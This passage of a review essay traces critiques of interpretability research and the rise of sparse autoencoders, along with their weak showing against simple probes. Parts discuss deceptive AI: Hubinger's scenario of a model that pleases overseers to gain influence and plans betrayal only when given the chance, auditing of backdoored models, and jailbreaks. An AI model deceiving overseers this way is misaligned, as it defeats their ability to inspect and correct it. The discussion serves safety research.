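Segerie objected to the theory about prediction, arguing that interpretability researchers explain surprises rather than predict them. People noticed grokking first and worked out the mechanism later. They also found the sudden improvement that comes with induction heads by measuring the model's performance during training, and learned from looking inside only that the heads appeared at the same time. Segerie asked for counterexamples, and in his later review he thought this claim had held up well.

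The confusing sentences about Mary are a small counterexample. Wang and colleagues used the mechanism to design inputs that they predicted would make the model fail more often, and it did. But they had already analyzed that model, while Nanda's theory is about future models.

A fair test would have two groups publish forecasts, before a larger model is trained, of which abilities will appear and roughly when. One group would use what researchers know about the internals of smaller models, and the other would use only those models' test scores. If the first group did better, the objection would fail. Defenders could reasonably say that 2023 was too early for this test, because researchers who still disagreed about what a feature is couldn't be expected to forecast much. That excuses the lack of predictions at the time but gives no reason to expect them later.

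### Deception that may not be visible inside

Segerie's argument about deception is more interesting because it would apply even if the tools were very good. Drawing on Hubinger, Segerie argues that an auditor could look inside a dangerous model for a plan to deceive and find nothing. A model that has never had a chance to seize power doesn't need such a plan, just as a cleaning robot in a factory doesn't need a plan for waking up in a jungle. The model may behave well because it reasons that pleasing its overseers is generally a good way to gain influence, and start planning a betrayal only when an opportunity comes up.

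Segerie also criticised the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking for dangerous ones, which Nanda called enumerative safety. A feature for guns might belong to a model that would shoot people or to one that recognises guns in order to report them. Similarly, a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. Some of the reasoning may also happen outside the network. If a model follows a recipe book, inspecting its activations won't reveal the recipe until the model reads it.

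Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, doubted that the mechanistic approach could compete here unless it succeeded on a huge scale. He estimated that even a very good explanation of a trillion-parameter model would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. It would have to cover almost any part picked at random, whereas existing explanations covered parts that researchers had chosen because they were easy. He thought methods that start from high-level questions about a model had a clearer route to being useful.

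These claims are partly testable. Researchers could test Greenblatt's by choosing components at random, explaining each one, and measuring how well the model performs when the explanation replaces the component. They could test Segerie's by training a model to misbehave when given a secret trigger, then asking auditors who don't know the trigger to find the problem. In his later review, Segerie conceded that calling auditing for deception "out of reach" had been a little too strong. He had been very surprised when simple probes caught models trained this way.

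A planted trigger answers only part of the question, though, because the researchers trained the bad behaviour into the model, so there is presumably something to find. In the case that worries Hubinger, no specific plan exists yet. An auditor could still look for a general habit of pleasing overseers to gain influence, or monitor the model while it works and catch the plan as it forms. Hubinger's argument therefore shows that a clean inspection before release wouldn't prove a model safe, but inspection could still be useful. A later post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, accepts that high reliability may be unattainable and recommends using every available tool together.

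### Could the research make AI more dangerous?

Segerie's last major objection was that interpretability could speed up AI progress more than it improved safety. He pointed out that knowledge of induction heads had already helped researchers design new architectures. A method very similar to the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional prediction from its middle layers, had made models run faster. Capabilities are also easier to measure than safety, so he expected engineers to find uses for the research sooner than safety teams would.

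Shah replied that this applies to any technique for building AI that does what people want. If it is a reason to stop interpretability research, it is also a reason to stop most alignment research. That doesn't show the harm is small, but it does mean Segerie needed a reason to single out interpretability.

If the objection that interpretability would boost AI capabilities were right, important improvements in leading models should have come from interpretability papers over time. Segerie later wrote that he had probably been wrong about the harm, because interpretability hadn't significantly boosted capabilities, though he wouldn't be that surprised if it one day led to a much more efficient kind of AI. This is an uncomfortable defence of the field, since interpretability had done little harm partly because it had produced little that anyone could use.

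### Arguments that it could never work

Some critics tried to show in advance that the whole project would fail. Peter Park's *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) used the idea of computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. Ecosystems are often irreducible because so many parts interact that no simpler model gives the right answer, whereas astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in its orbit a million years from now.

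Park argued that a very capable AI and its environment would plausibly be irreducible too. If so, studying the circuits is no substitute for running the AI in the exact environment where people will use it. He compared Anthropic's plans with the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to build a causally accurate model of the brain from the bottom up, which he said "crashed and burned".

But safety researchers don't need to predict everything a model does. One commenter, Erik, pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Whether a model will betray us might be predictable in the same way. Another commenter, Beth, observed that people make useful predictions about each other from goals and habits, although human brains are surely as complicated as Park's examples.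 Park agreed, and said his point was that those goals are hard to read from the brain itself.

That is a much weaker claim, and the comparison with neuroscience does little to support it. A commenter called Beren noted that interpretability researchers know exactly how the parts of a network are connected. They can read every activation perfectly, change any of them and repeat the experiment on an identical copy. Neuroscientists can do none of this with a brain. Beren also suspected that the Human Brain Project had suffered from ordinary mismanagement and hype.

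No test could establish irreducibility in Park's broad sense, because failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. The weaker claim could be tested by having researchers predict from a model's internals whether it will break a rule in an unfamiliar setting, then putting the model in that setting. If they do no better than people who have only watched the model in familiar settings, Park has a point in practice, whether or not the broad claim is true.

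A related argument, from cryptography, is that a network could in principle hide a harmful behaviour so well that no feasible inspection would find it. Dmitry Vaintrob accepts this in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* (2025), but doubts that we can infer much from it about real networks. Training produces only networks that it can learn, and these needn't resemble the worst case. Similarly, no method can prove the important facts about every possible program, but engineers do verify some of the programs that people use.

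This seems right. It replaces a claim of impossibility with an open question about what training tends to produce, which researchers can study by looking for hidden behaviours in ordinary trained models. But it doesn't make success likely. Vaintrob gives none of his hopeful scenarios a definite chance above 50%, and he worries more that useful methods will arrive too late than about either of the arguments from principle.

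### Casper's demand for tools that work

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, was less interested in what was possible in principle. He begins *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of 12 posts, with a gap between research and engineering. If a main goal of interpretability is to help align very intelligent systems, he asks, "shouldn't we be seeing tools that are more helpful on real world problems?"

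Casper wanted researchers to judge their methods as engineers would, by comparing them with other ways of doing the same job. Segerie, who drew heavily on Casper's series, illustrated the double standard with a 2023 result in which a team found prompts that broke leading chatbots' safeguards without looking inside the models. He suspected that the AI safety community would have been wildly excited if interpretability researchers had found such prompts by studying circuits. In a LessWrong comment, Casper also complained that the safety community's interpretability researchers were insular and had done a lot of unproductive work on toy problems.

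In AXRP (2023), Casper discussed his proposed remedy, a benchmark he had worked on that checks whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. The researchers who plant the Trojan know the right answer, so a tool can't pass by giving a merely plausible explanation. A tool that can't find a planted fault is hardly ready to look for unknown ones, though a tool that passes might still miss problems that arose naturally.

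The philosopher and AI researcher Abram Demski read Segerie's critique while deciding whether to do more interpretability work, and it mostly didn't dissuade him. He wrote that much of it amounted to saying existing work was unimpressive, and he replied, "We can just do better work." That is a fair answer to anyone who says the field can't succeed, but a weaker one to Casper, who was asking for better work and had a way to tell whether it was better.

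Casper did find some work impressive. Segerie discusses five papers from Casper's list in the appendix to his post, and none of them reverse-engineers a circuit in a language model. In one, Redwood Research, the organisation behind most of the work on the name circuit, built a classifier to detect descriptions of injuries. People searched for passages it would miss, helped by a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced its output. After the team trained the classifier on such passages, the share of injuries it missed on ordinary examples fell from 2.5% to 0.003%. But someone using the tool could still find a passage that fooled it in 26 minutes, up from 13.

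## 2023 to 2024: sparse autoencoders and how their progress was measured

Wang and colleagues left the multilayer perceptrons in GPT-2 small unexplained. Neurons in these layers are hard to interpret because many respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An auditor who sees that this neuron is active learns very little about what the model is processing.

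### Why one neuron might respond to many things

The leading explanation was superposition, in which features share neurons. Anthropic's team had argued in 2022 that features can do this without much confusion if they are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

A network with two activations can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the weighted sums for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A later layer that ignores negative numbers then detects only the first feature. If the first two features are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the weighted sums are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features look half as strong as they are. This error matters little if the two rarely occur together. Real networks have thousands of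 activations, which leaves room for a huge number of directions that barely interfere with each other.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks without superposition, but gave up because the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain why with a network that has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict one of four equally common tokens, A to D. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition. This makes neurons like the one that responds to Korean and citations weaker evidence for superposition than they first appear. Researchers challenged the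 superposition hypothesis itself in 2026.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The team turned instead to the sparse autoencoder, which leaves the model as it is and translates its activations afterwards. An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes the list of activations x and computes a strength fᵢ for each latent, or dictionary entry:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ · x is a weighted sum of the activations, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the latents' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant c:

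x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Each direction is fixed at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by using tiny strengths and long directions. An SAE usually has many more latents than the layer has activations, so without the penalty it could rebuild the activations perfectly from latents that nobody can interpret.

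The French example from earlier shows how the two terms conflict. Suppose one latent has the direction for French, (0.6, 0.8), and another has a direction for English, (0.8, −0.6). A French sentence with one borrowed English word produces the activations (3.4, 3.7), which is 5 times the French direction plus 0.5 times the English one. With λ = 2 and c = 0, these are some of the SAE's options:

| French latent | English latent | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
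|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 10 | 10.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.25 | 8 | 9.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.25 | 6 | 10.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 25.25 | 0 | 25.25 |

The third row has the lowest loss the SAE can reach, lower than the accurate description in the first row. But it omits the trace of English and gives French a strength of 4 instead of the true 5, an error called shrinkage. With λ = 0.2, the best strengths would be 4.9 and 0.4, so the SAE would keep the English and the reconstruction would be nearly perfect. In a real model, however, a low penalty also leaves hundreds of weak latents active that nobody can interpret. No formula determines the right λ, because nobody knows the true list of features.

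### What Anthropic found

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, about the simplest language model they didn't understand. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion sets of activations, and mostly studied one with 4,096 latents. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues developed the same approach in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

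Adam Jermyn, an Anthropic researcher, rated how interpretable latents and neurons were without knowing which were which. Because many neurons seem to have a single meaning if you look only at the text that activates them most, Jermyn also rated examples of weaker activation. The median score for latents was 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn couldn't guess what it represented. The team also had Claude write an explanation of each latent and neuron, then use the explanation to judge which tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

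Relying on a single rater who had also worked on the method was a weakness, but other evidence supported the ratings. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated one latent, and setting that latent to a high value made the model write Arabic script. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model, most of the latents either responded to single tokens or couldn't be interpreted. This suggests the original SAE had found something the model learned, not just patterns in the text.

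So by the truth standard this was real progress, but only compared with neurons, which are easy to improve on. The model was also tiny, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a model that people used.

Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the network. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

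Some latents were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE had trained only on text. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest natural value, Claude said it was the bridge. Another responded to bugs in three programming languages but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising its value made the model invent an error message for correct code, and lowering it made the model respond to buggy code with the output the code would have given without the bug.

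The team chose these examples because they were easy to interpret. For a fairer comparison, it took 100 latents and 100 neurons at random and had Claude 3 Opus explain them and predict when they would activate. The latents again did clearly better. Claude 3 Opus also rated, from 0 to 3, how well a latent's description matched the text that activated it. Ratings like this measure specificity, or whether the concept is present when the latent is active. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring sensitivity, or whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. An auditor needs both, because a latent that activates only when the concept is present can still miss many of the times it appears.

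The larger dictionaries also had a higher share of dead latents, which didn't activate once in 10 million tokens. The share was 65% in the largest dictionary and 2% in the smallest, so the largest had only about 11 times as many working latents despite being 32 times the size. The team thought it was probably still orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and estimated that finding them all with existing methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

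Anthropic also reported latents for deception, power-seeking, biological weapons and scam emails, which connected the work to safety. Turning up the scam latent made Claude write a scam email it would normally refuse to write. But Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to infer much from these latents, because a model trained on many stories about betrayal will naturally represent betrayal. They also didn't rigorously compare their latents with other ways of steering a model. In a few small trials, directions made from one or a few contrasting examples were harder to interpret than the latents and usually steered the model less well, but the team said they didn't yet know whether the latents' advantage would matter in practice.

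### Google DeepMind's variants and Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, including work on removing shrinkage. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues noted that the ordinary encoder determines both which latents are active and how strong they are, but the sparsity penalty is needed only for the first. Their Gated SAE separates the two steps and applies the penalty only to the first.

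The team's later JumpReLU SAE does this more simply, with a threshold θ for each latent. If the encoder's score z is above θ, the latent's strength is z, and otherwise it is zero. The penalty is λ multiplied by the number of active latents, however strong they are. In the French example, a threshold of 1 would still remove the trace of English, but French would stay at 5. With λ = 2, the loss would be 0.25 + 2 = 2.25, and reducing French below 5 would not lower it.

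The team then trained JumpReLU SAEs on a scale that few groups outside industry had the resources to match. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. They covered every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's open model, and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Training the SAEs took more than 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of activations on disk.

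Lieberum and colleagues justified the expense by arguing that Google could train the SAEs once so that everyone else wouldn't have to train their own. That is a good argument if many people use the SAEs for something worthwhile, and the team said the real test would be how much the SAEs helped later research. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Google released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, in 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

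### What the measures missed

Researchers usually compared SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations at a given sparsity. They measured sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on a token. To measure accuracy, they often replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checked how much worse the model predicted text. They considered a new design better if it worsened the predictions less at the same L0.

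One version of this measure, loss recovered, compares the damage with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 3.0 normally, 4.0 when a layer outputs zeros and 3.21 with the SAE. The SAE avoids 0.79 of that 1.0 increase, so it recovers 79% of the loss. Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for their main dictionary and 94.5% for their largest, which had 131,072 latents. Not every latent had a clear meaning, so an SAE can recover 79% of the loss even if researchers understand much less of the layer. Partly for this reason, Bricken and colleagues advised readers to treat these numbers with significant caution.

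The percentage also depends on how much the model relies on the activations. If zeros raise the loss from 3.0 to 11.0, an SAE that raises it to 3.4 recovers 95%. In the earlier example, where zeros raise the loss only to 4.0, an SAE with the same increase of 0.4 recovers only 60%. Lieberum and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the increase in loss itself, but nobody knew how small it had to be before an SAE was good enough for an audit.

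SAEs with better scores weren't reliably easier to interpret, let alone more useful. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents to match the accuracy of ordinary ones, which was a big improvement by the field's own measure. Rajamanoharan and colleagues then asked experienced raters whether latents of both kinds were interpretable, without telling them which were which. Counting "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the Gated latents scored only 0.13 points higher on average, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.06). Templeton and colleagues tried another change to the penalty, which improved the scores but made the latents less interpretable, for reasons they couldn't identify.

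Larger dictionaries also score better, but the extra latents may not represent new concepts. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from 512 to 4,096 latents, one latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as text, split into three. One seemed to respond most to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. At 16,384 latents, there were many more base64 latents. The distinctions were real, but the single latent may be more useful to someone who wants to know whether a model is processing base64.

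Automatic interpretability scores seem closer to what researchers want. A language model reads examples of text that activate a latent, along with some that don't, and writes an explanation. It then uses the explanation to estimate how strongly the latent will activate on new passages. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the latent's actual activations, usually averaged over all the latents.

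In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an absurd SAE that would do very well on that average. Nearly every latent responds to one particular pair of words, such as "prime minister", so it is trivial to explain. The few remaining latents do the rest of the reconstruction and needn't mean anything.

As an invented example, suppose an SAE has 98,000 word-pair latents that score 0.9 each and 2,000 other latents that score 0.1 each. The plain average is (98,000 × 0.9 + 2,000 × 0.1) / 100,000 ≈ 0.88, which looks excellent. But on a typical token, perhaps one word-pair latent and 1,000 of the others are active. Weighting each latent by how often it is active gives an average of (1 × 0.9 + 1,000 × 0.1) / 1,001 ≈ 0.10. Someone who looked at the latents active on a typical sentence would be able to make sense of almost none of them.

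An SAE this extreme would stand out on L0, because 1,000 active latents is far too many, but milder cases would not. L0 is only the average number of active latents per token, so 100 latents that are each active on half of all tokens add as much to it as 50,000 that are each active on one token in a thousand. Smith and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs contained latents that were active on a large share of tokens and often seemed uninterpretable. They could remove most of these by changing the penalty, but this slightly reduced reconstruction accuracy, so the SAE scored a little worse on the field's main measure.

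Weighting by frequency also has a drawback for safety work. A latent for biological weapons is rarely active, so it would barely affect the weighted average, even though an auditor might care about it most. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages.

Neither average is likely to catch feature absorption, in which a latent for a general property fails to activate in specific cases because a more specialised latent already represents the property there. Suppose one latent represents words that start with S, with the direction (1, 0), and another represents the model's remaining information about the word "short", with the direction (0, 1). The word "short" produces the activations (1, 1). Using both latents reconstructs these perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ in an ordinary SAE. But a single latent for "short" with the direction (0.71, 0.71) also reconstructs them perfectly, with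 a penalty of only about 1.41λ. Training therefore merges the S direction into the latent for "short", and the general latent does not activate on that word but still activates on "sand" and "silver".

Anyone who looked at what activates the general latent would reasonably label it "starts with S". The label would pass a test of specificity, since every word that activates the latent does start with S, and the scorer would probably never see "short" among its few examples. Reconstruction is unchanged and sparsity improves, so those measures wouldn't reveal the problem either. A latent for deception with the same flaw might respond to most lies but miss a particular kind that has its own latent, and an auditor who relied on it would have no warning. The flaw may be fixable. Smith and colleagues thought the Matryoshka SAE, a newer design with a fairly small change to the loss, had made substantial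 progress on it.

Researchers knew at the time that these measures were weak. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a satisfactory one in 2023 without finding it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cautioned that even interpretable latents might not be useful, and Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the field had no consensus on a reliable metric. Researchers still used the measures because they were quick and allowed designs to be compared. The measures were sensible for catching SAEs that plainly didn't work, but they were a poor basis for deciding how much effort the method deserved. Casper had asked in 2023 for tests on tasks people wanted done, but researchers didn't run many such tests against simple baselines until early 2025.

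In December 2025 Nanda's team gave a similar account of its own work. It had hoped that SAEs would make any activation interpretable, but felt it had learned little about whether they could in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 results. It had found that nothing broke at larger scales and had developed designs with lower reconstruction error, but it didn't know what else a lower error implied. The team concluded that it had made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster by measuring SAEs on tasks instead of on reconstruction and sparsity.

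## Early 2025: sparse autoencoders against simple baselines, and Google DeepMind's decision

By the end of 2024, researchers had little evidence that using an SAE helped anyone do a useful task better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for some, and Smith and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with a task as hard as detecting a deceptive model, "they should enable us to do something new today".

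They wanted a task that other people cared about, that they could score objectively, and that gave SAEs a good chance of winning. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot. A request counted as harmful if the user wanted help doing harm, whether or not the model refused.

### A detector for harmful requests

The usual tool for this job is a dense probe, a linear probe on all of a layer's activations. It has thousands of weights, so it can learn almost any pattern that happens to separate the training examples. If every harmless example is a question and every harmful one is a command, the probe may partly learn to detect question marks and then tend to miss harmful requests phrased as questions.

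Smith and colleagues thought a probe on a few SAE latents would be less prone to this. If the latents matched concepts the model uses, such as danger or violence, a probe limited to a handful of them should pick out the relevant ones and have little capacity to learn accidental patterns. They thought it might generalise better than the dense probe out of distribution, to requests from other sources, but didn't expect it to do better on requests like those in training.

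The team ran the test on Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model, using activations from layer 20, where probes worked most reliably. The harmful training examples came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team combined harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. It also paired some alarming texts with innocuous requests, such as counting the words in the text. A probe that reacted only to alarming words would misclassify these examples.

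The team had 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kinds. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from different datasets, including one of harmless requests that sound toxic, which chatbots often refuse by mistake. They also included jailbreaks and innocuous rewrites that were not in the training data.

The metric was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold a company sets for blocking requests.

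The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. It misranked roughly one pair in a thousand on requests unlike any it had trained on, which surprised the team.

No single latent from the original SAEs could fit even the training set. Probes on several latents did much better. Smith and colleagues say in their summary that about 20 latents were needed to fit the training set, though in their detailed results five or more largely closed the gap. These probes were also nearly perfect on the validation set but did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set. Contrary to the prediction, the dense probe generalised well and the sparse ones didn't.

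The SAEs may have fallen short because they had never been trained on chatbot conversations. The team therefore fine-tuned them by training them a little further on chat data, and also trained some from scratch on chat data alone. Both methods helped by about the same amount. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and in some cases the best single latent came close to the probe's performance.

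The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe isn't limited to a few latents, so if it does worse than a probe on the real activations, the SAE has probably lost something relevant. On familiar data, it scored less than 0.003 below the probe on the real activations. On the OOD set, the gap was 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with a fine-tuned one. A drop from 0.999 to about 0.95 means ranking one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in a thousand. An SAE that preserves nearly everything a probe needs on familiar requests can therefore still lose a good deal of it on unfamiliar ones.

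SAEs did help to find a flaw in the data. When the team looked at the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, one seemed to respond to question marks, and only Alpaca contained questions. The team wasn't sure it would have noticed this without the SAE, except by reading the data. It removed this and other formatting differences before running the final comparison, so the dense probe trained on data that an SAE had helped to clean. Without that help, the probe would presumably have generalised worse.

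### 113 more datasets

A single task could easily have been ill-suited to SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a name belonged to a basketball player, whether a headline had appeared on the front page, or whether one sentence followed logically from another.

For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression, the linear probe described earlier.

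Kantamneni and colleagues also asked a more practical question than which method does best on average. They tested whether someone who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data and then uses it on new data gets better results when SAE probes are among the options. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test. It guards against the common mistake of trying dozens of SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the final test, even though nobody could have known in advance which one that would be.

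With plenty of clean data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding an option can lower performance because a method sometimes scores best on the validation data by luck. The researchers then tried harder conditions, where they thought a small set of meaningful latents should be most useful. Cutting the training data to as few as two examples, or making one class as rare as 5%, gave SAE probes no meaningful advantage. The researchers also corrupted up to half of the labels and, for eight datasets, tested the probes on a different kind of text from the training data. Validation data would have been misleading in these two cases, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe again did no better on average.

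In one of the failures, a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English texts. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't activate on the French phrase. Anyone who had looked at its English examples would have labelled it "living rooms" and trusted it.

Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single biology task, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the comparison was unfair because the baselines still used only the last token. The researchers then built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to give weight to, and the share fell to 8.7%.

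Kantamneni and Engels had titled an earlier post on the subject *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, but they later changed their minds. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and were tricked several times by promising results that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers had steadily improved reconstruction at a given sparsity over those fourteen months, so this is fairly direct evidence that the field's main measure of progress hadn't tracked usefulness, at least for probing.

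Like DeepMind's team, Kantamneni and colleagues found that they could use latents to find bad data. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but it also activated on sentences labelled as correct in a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the label in 25% of cases. An ordinary probe also flagged mislabelled sentences, but the latent was more accurate on them. In a dataset for distinguishing AI-written text from human text, the researchers used a punctuation latent to discover that the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They could also find this with an ordinary probe, by running it on millions of tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest.

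### Steering and unlearning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs in *AxBench* on steering, which changes a model's activations, as well as on probing, which only reads them. For each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts and tried to make the model include each concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

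The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A single 0 makes the whole score 0, which is sensible because a model steered too hard can mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence and stop making sense. For detection, the researchers tested whether each method could identify which texts contained the concept.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
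|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

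Difference in means, one of the simplest methods, works like the contrasting prompts described earlier but averages over many texts with and without the concept. It beat the SAE latents on both tasks. Prompting, which here meant telling the model to include the concept, scored more than five times as high as SAE steering.

The table is less damning for SAEs than it looks, because prompting beat every other steering method too, and the linear probe, which did so well at detection, steered worse than the SAE. The concepts also came from automatic descriptions of SAE latents, and these descriptions were often shallow or wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that this was partly why the SAEs performed poorly. When they ignored the descriptions and used 144 labelled examples to choose a latent for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. This closed most of the detection gap but didn't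 improve steering, and a classifier that only counted words did almost as well at detection, scoring 0.914.

Prompting is the right baseline for someone who wants a chatbot to talk about bridges. It is less relevant to an auditor who wants to change something the model may not change on request, such as its awareness that it is being tested. An auditor should be more worried that difference in means also beat sparse autoencoders.

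The unlearning test came first, in October 2024. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from two small Gemma models without harming their other knowledge. They measured this with multiple-choice questions. A model can get one in four right by chance, so they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for the older model.

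The researchers chose latents that were active on text about dangerous biology but rarely on ordinary text. In a detailed test of one latent, switching it off had no noticeable effect on the model's answer, which counts against the idea that the model used that latent to represent the knowledge. To remove knowledge, the researchers had to set latents to large negative values whenever the latents became active. With 10 to 20 latents, this removed about as much knowledge as the baseline, a method that fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on dangerous text. The SAE method did more damage than the baseline to answers on unrelated subjects such as geography and history, but less to the model's predictions of ordinary web text.

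The researchers then checked whether the particular latents mattered. They intervened whenever the chosen latents were active, but changed random latents instead. Unlearning got much worse on the newer model, but the random latents worked just as well on the older one, so the intervention there may simply have disrupted the model whenever the subject came up. The baseline also had odd effects, such as the older model answering "A" to 62% of the questions after fine-tuning.

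### What Google DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues found their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". The three studies above also influenced them, as did work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. The overall pattern concerned them most. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat baselines. The clear wins they knew of were mostly in niche settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text.

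The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment and exploring other directions". Fundamental research meant work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. The team would keep them as a tool and expected them to be useful in some situations, especially for exploring mysterious failures in a model. It speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs", but said it didn't think they were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. It might return to the research if it found a promising direction or somebody fixed the main flaws.

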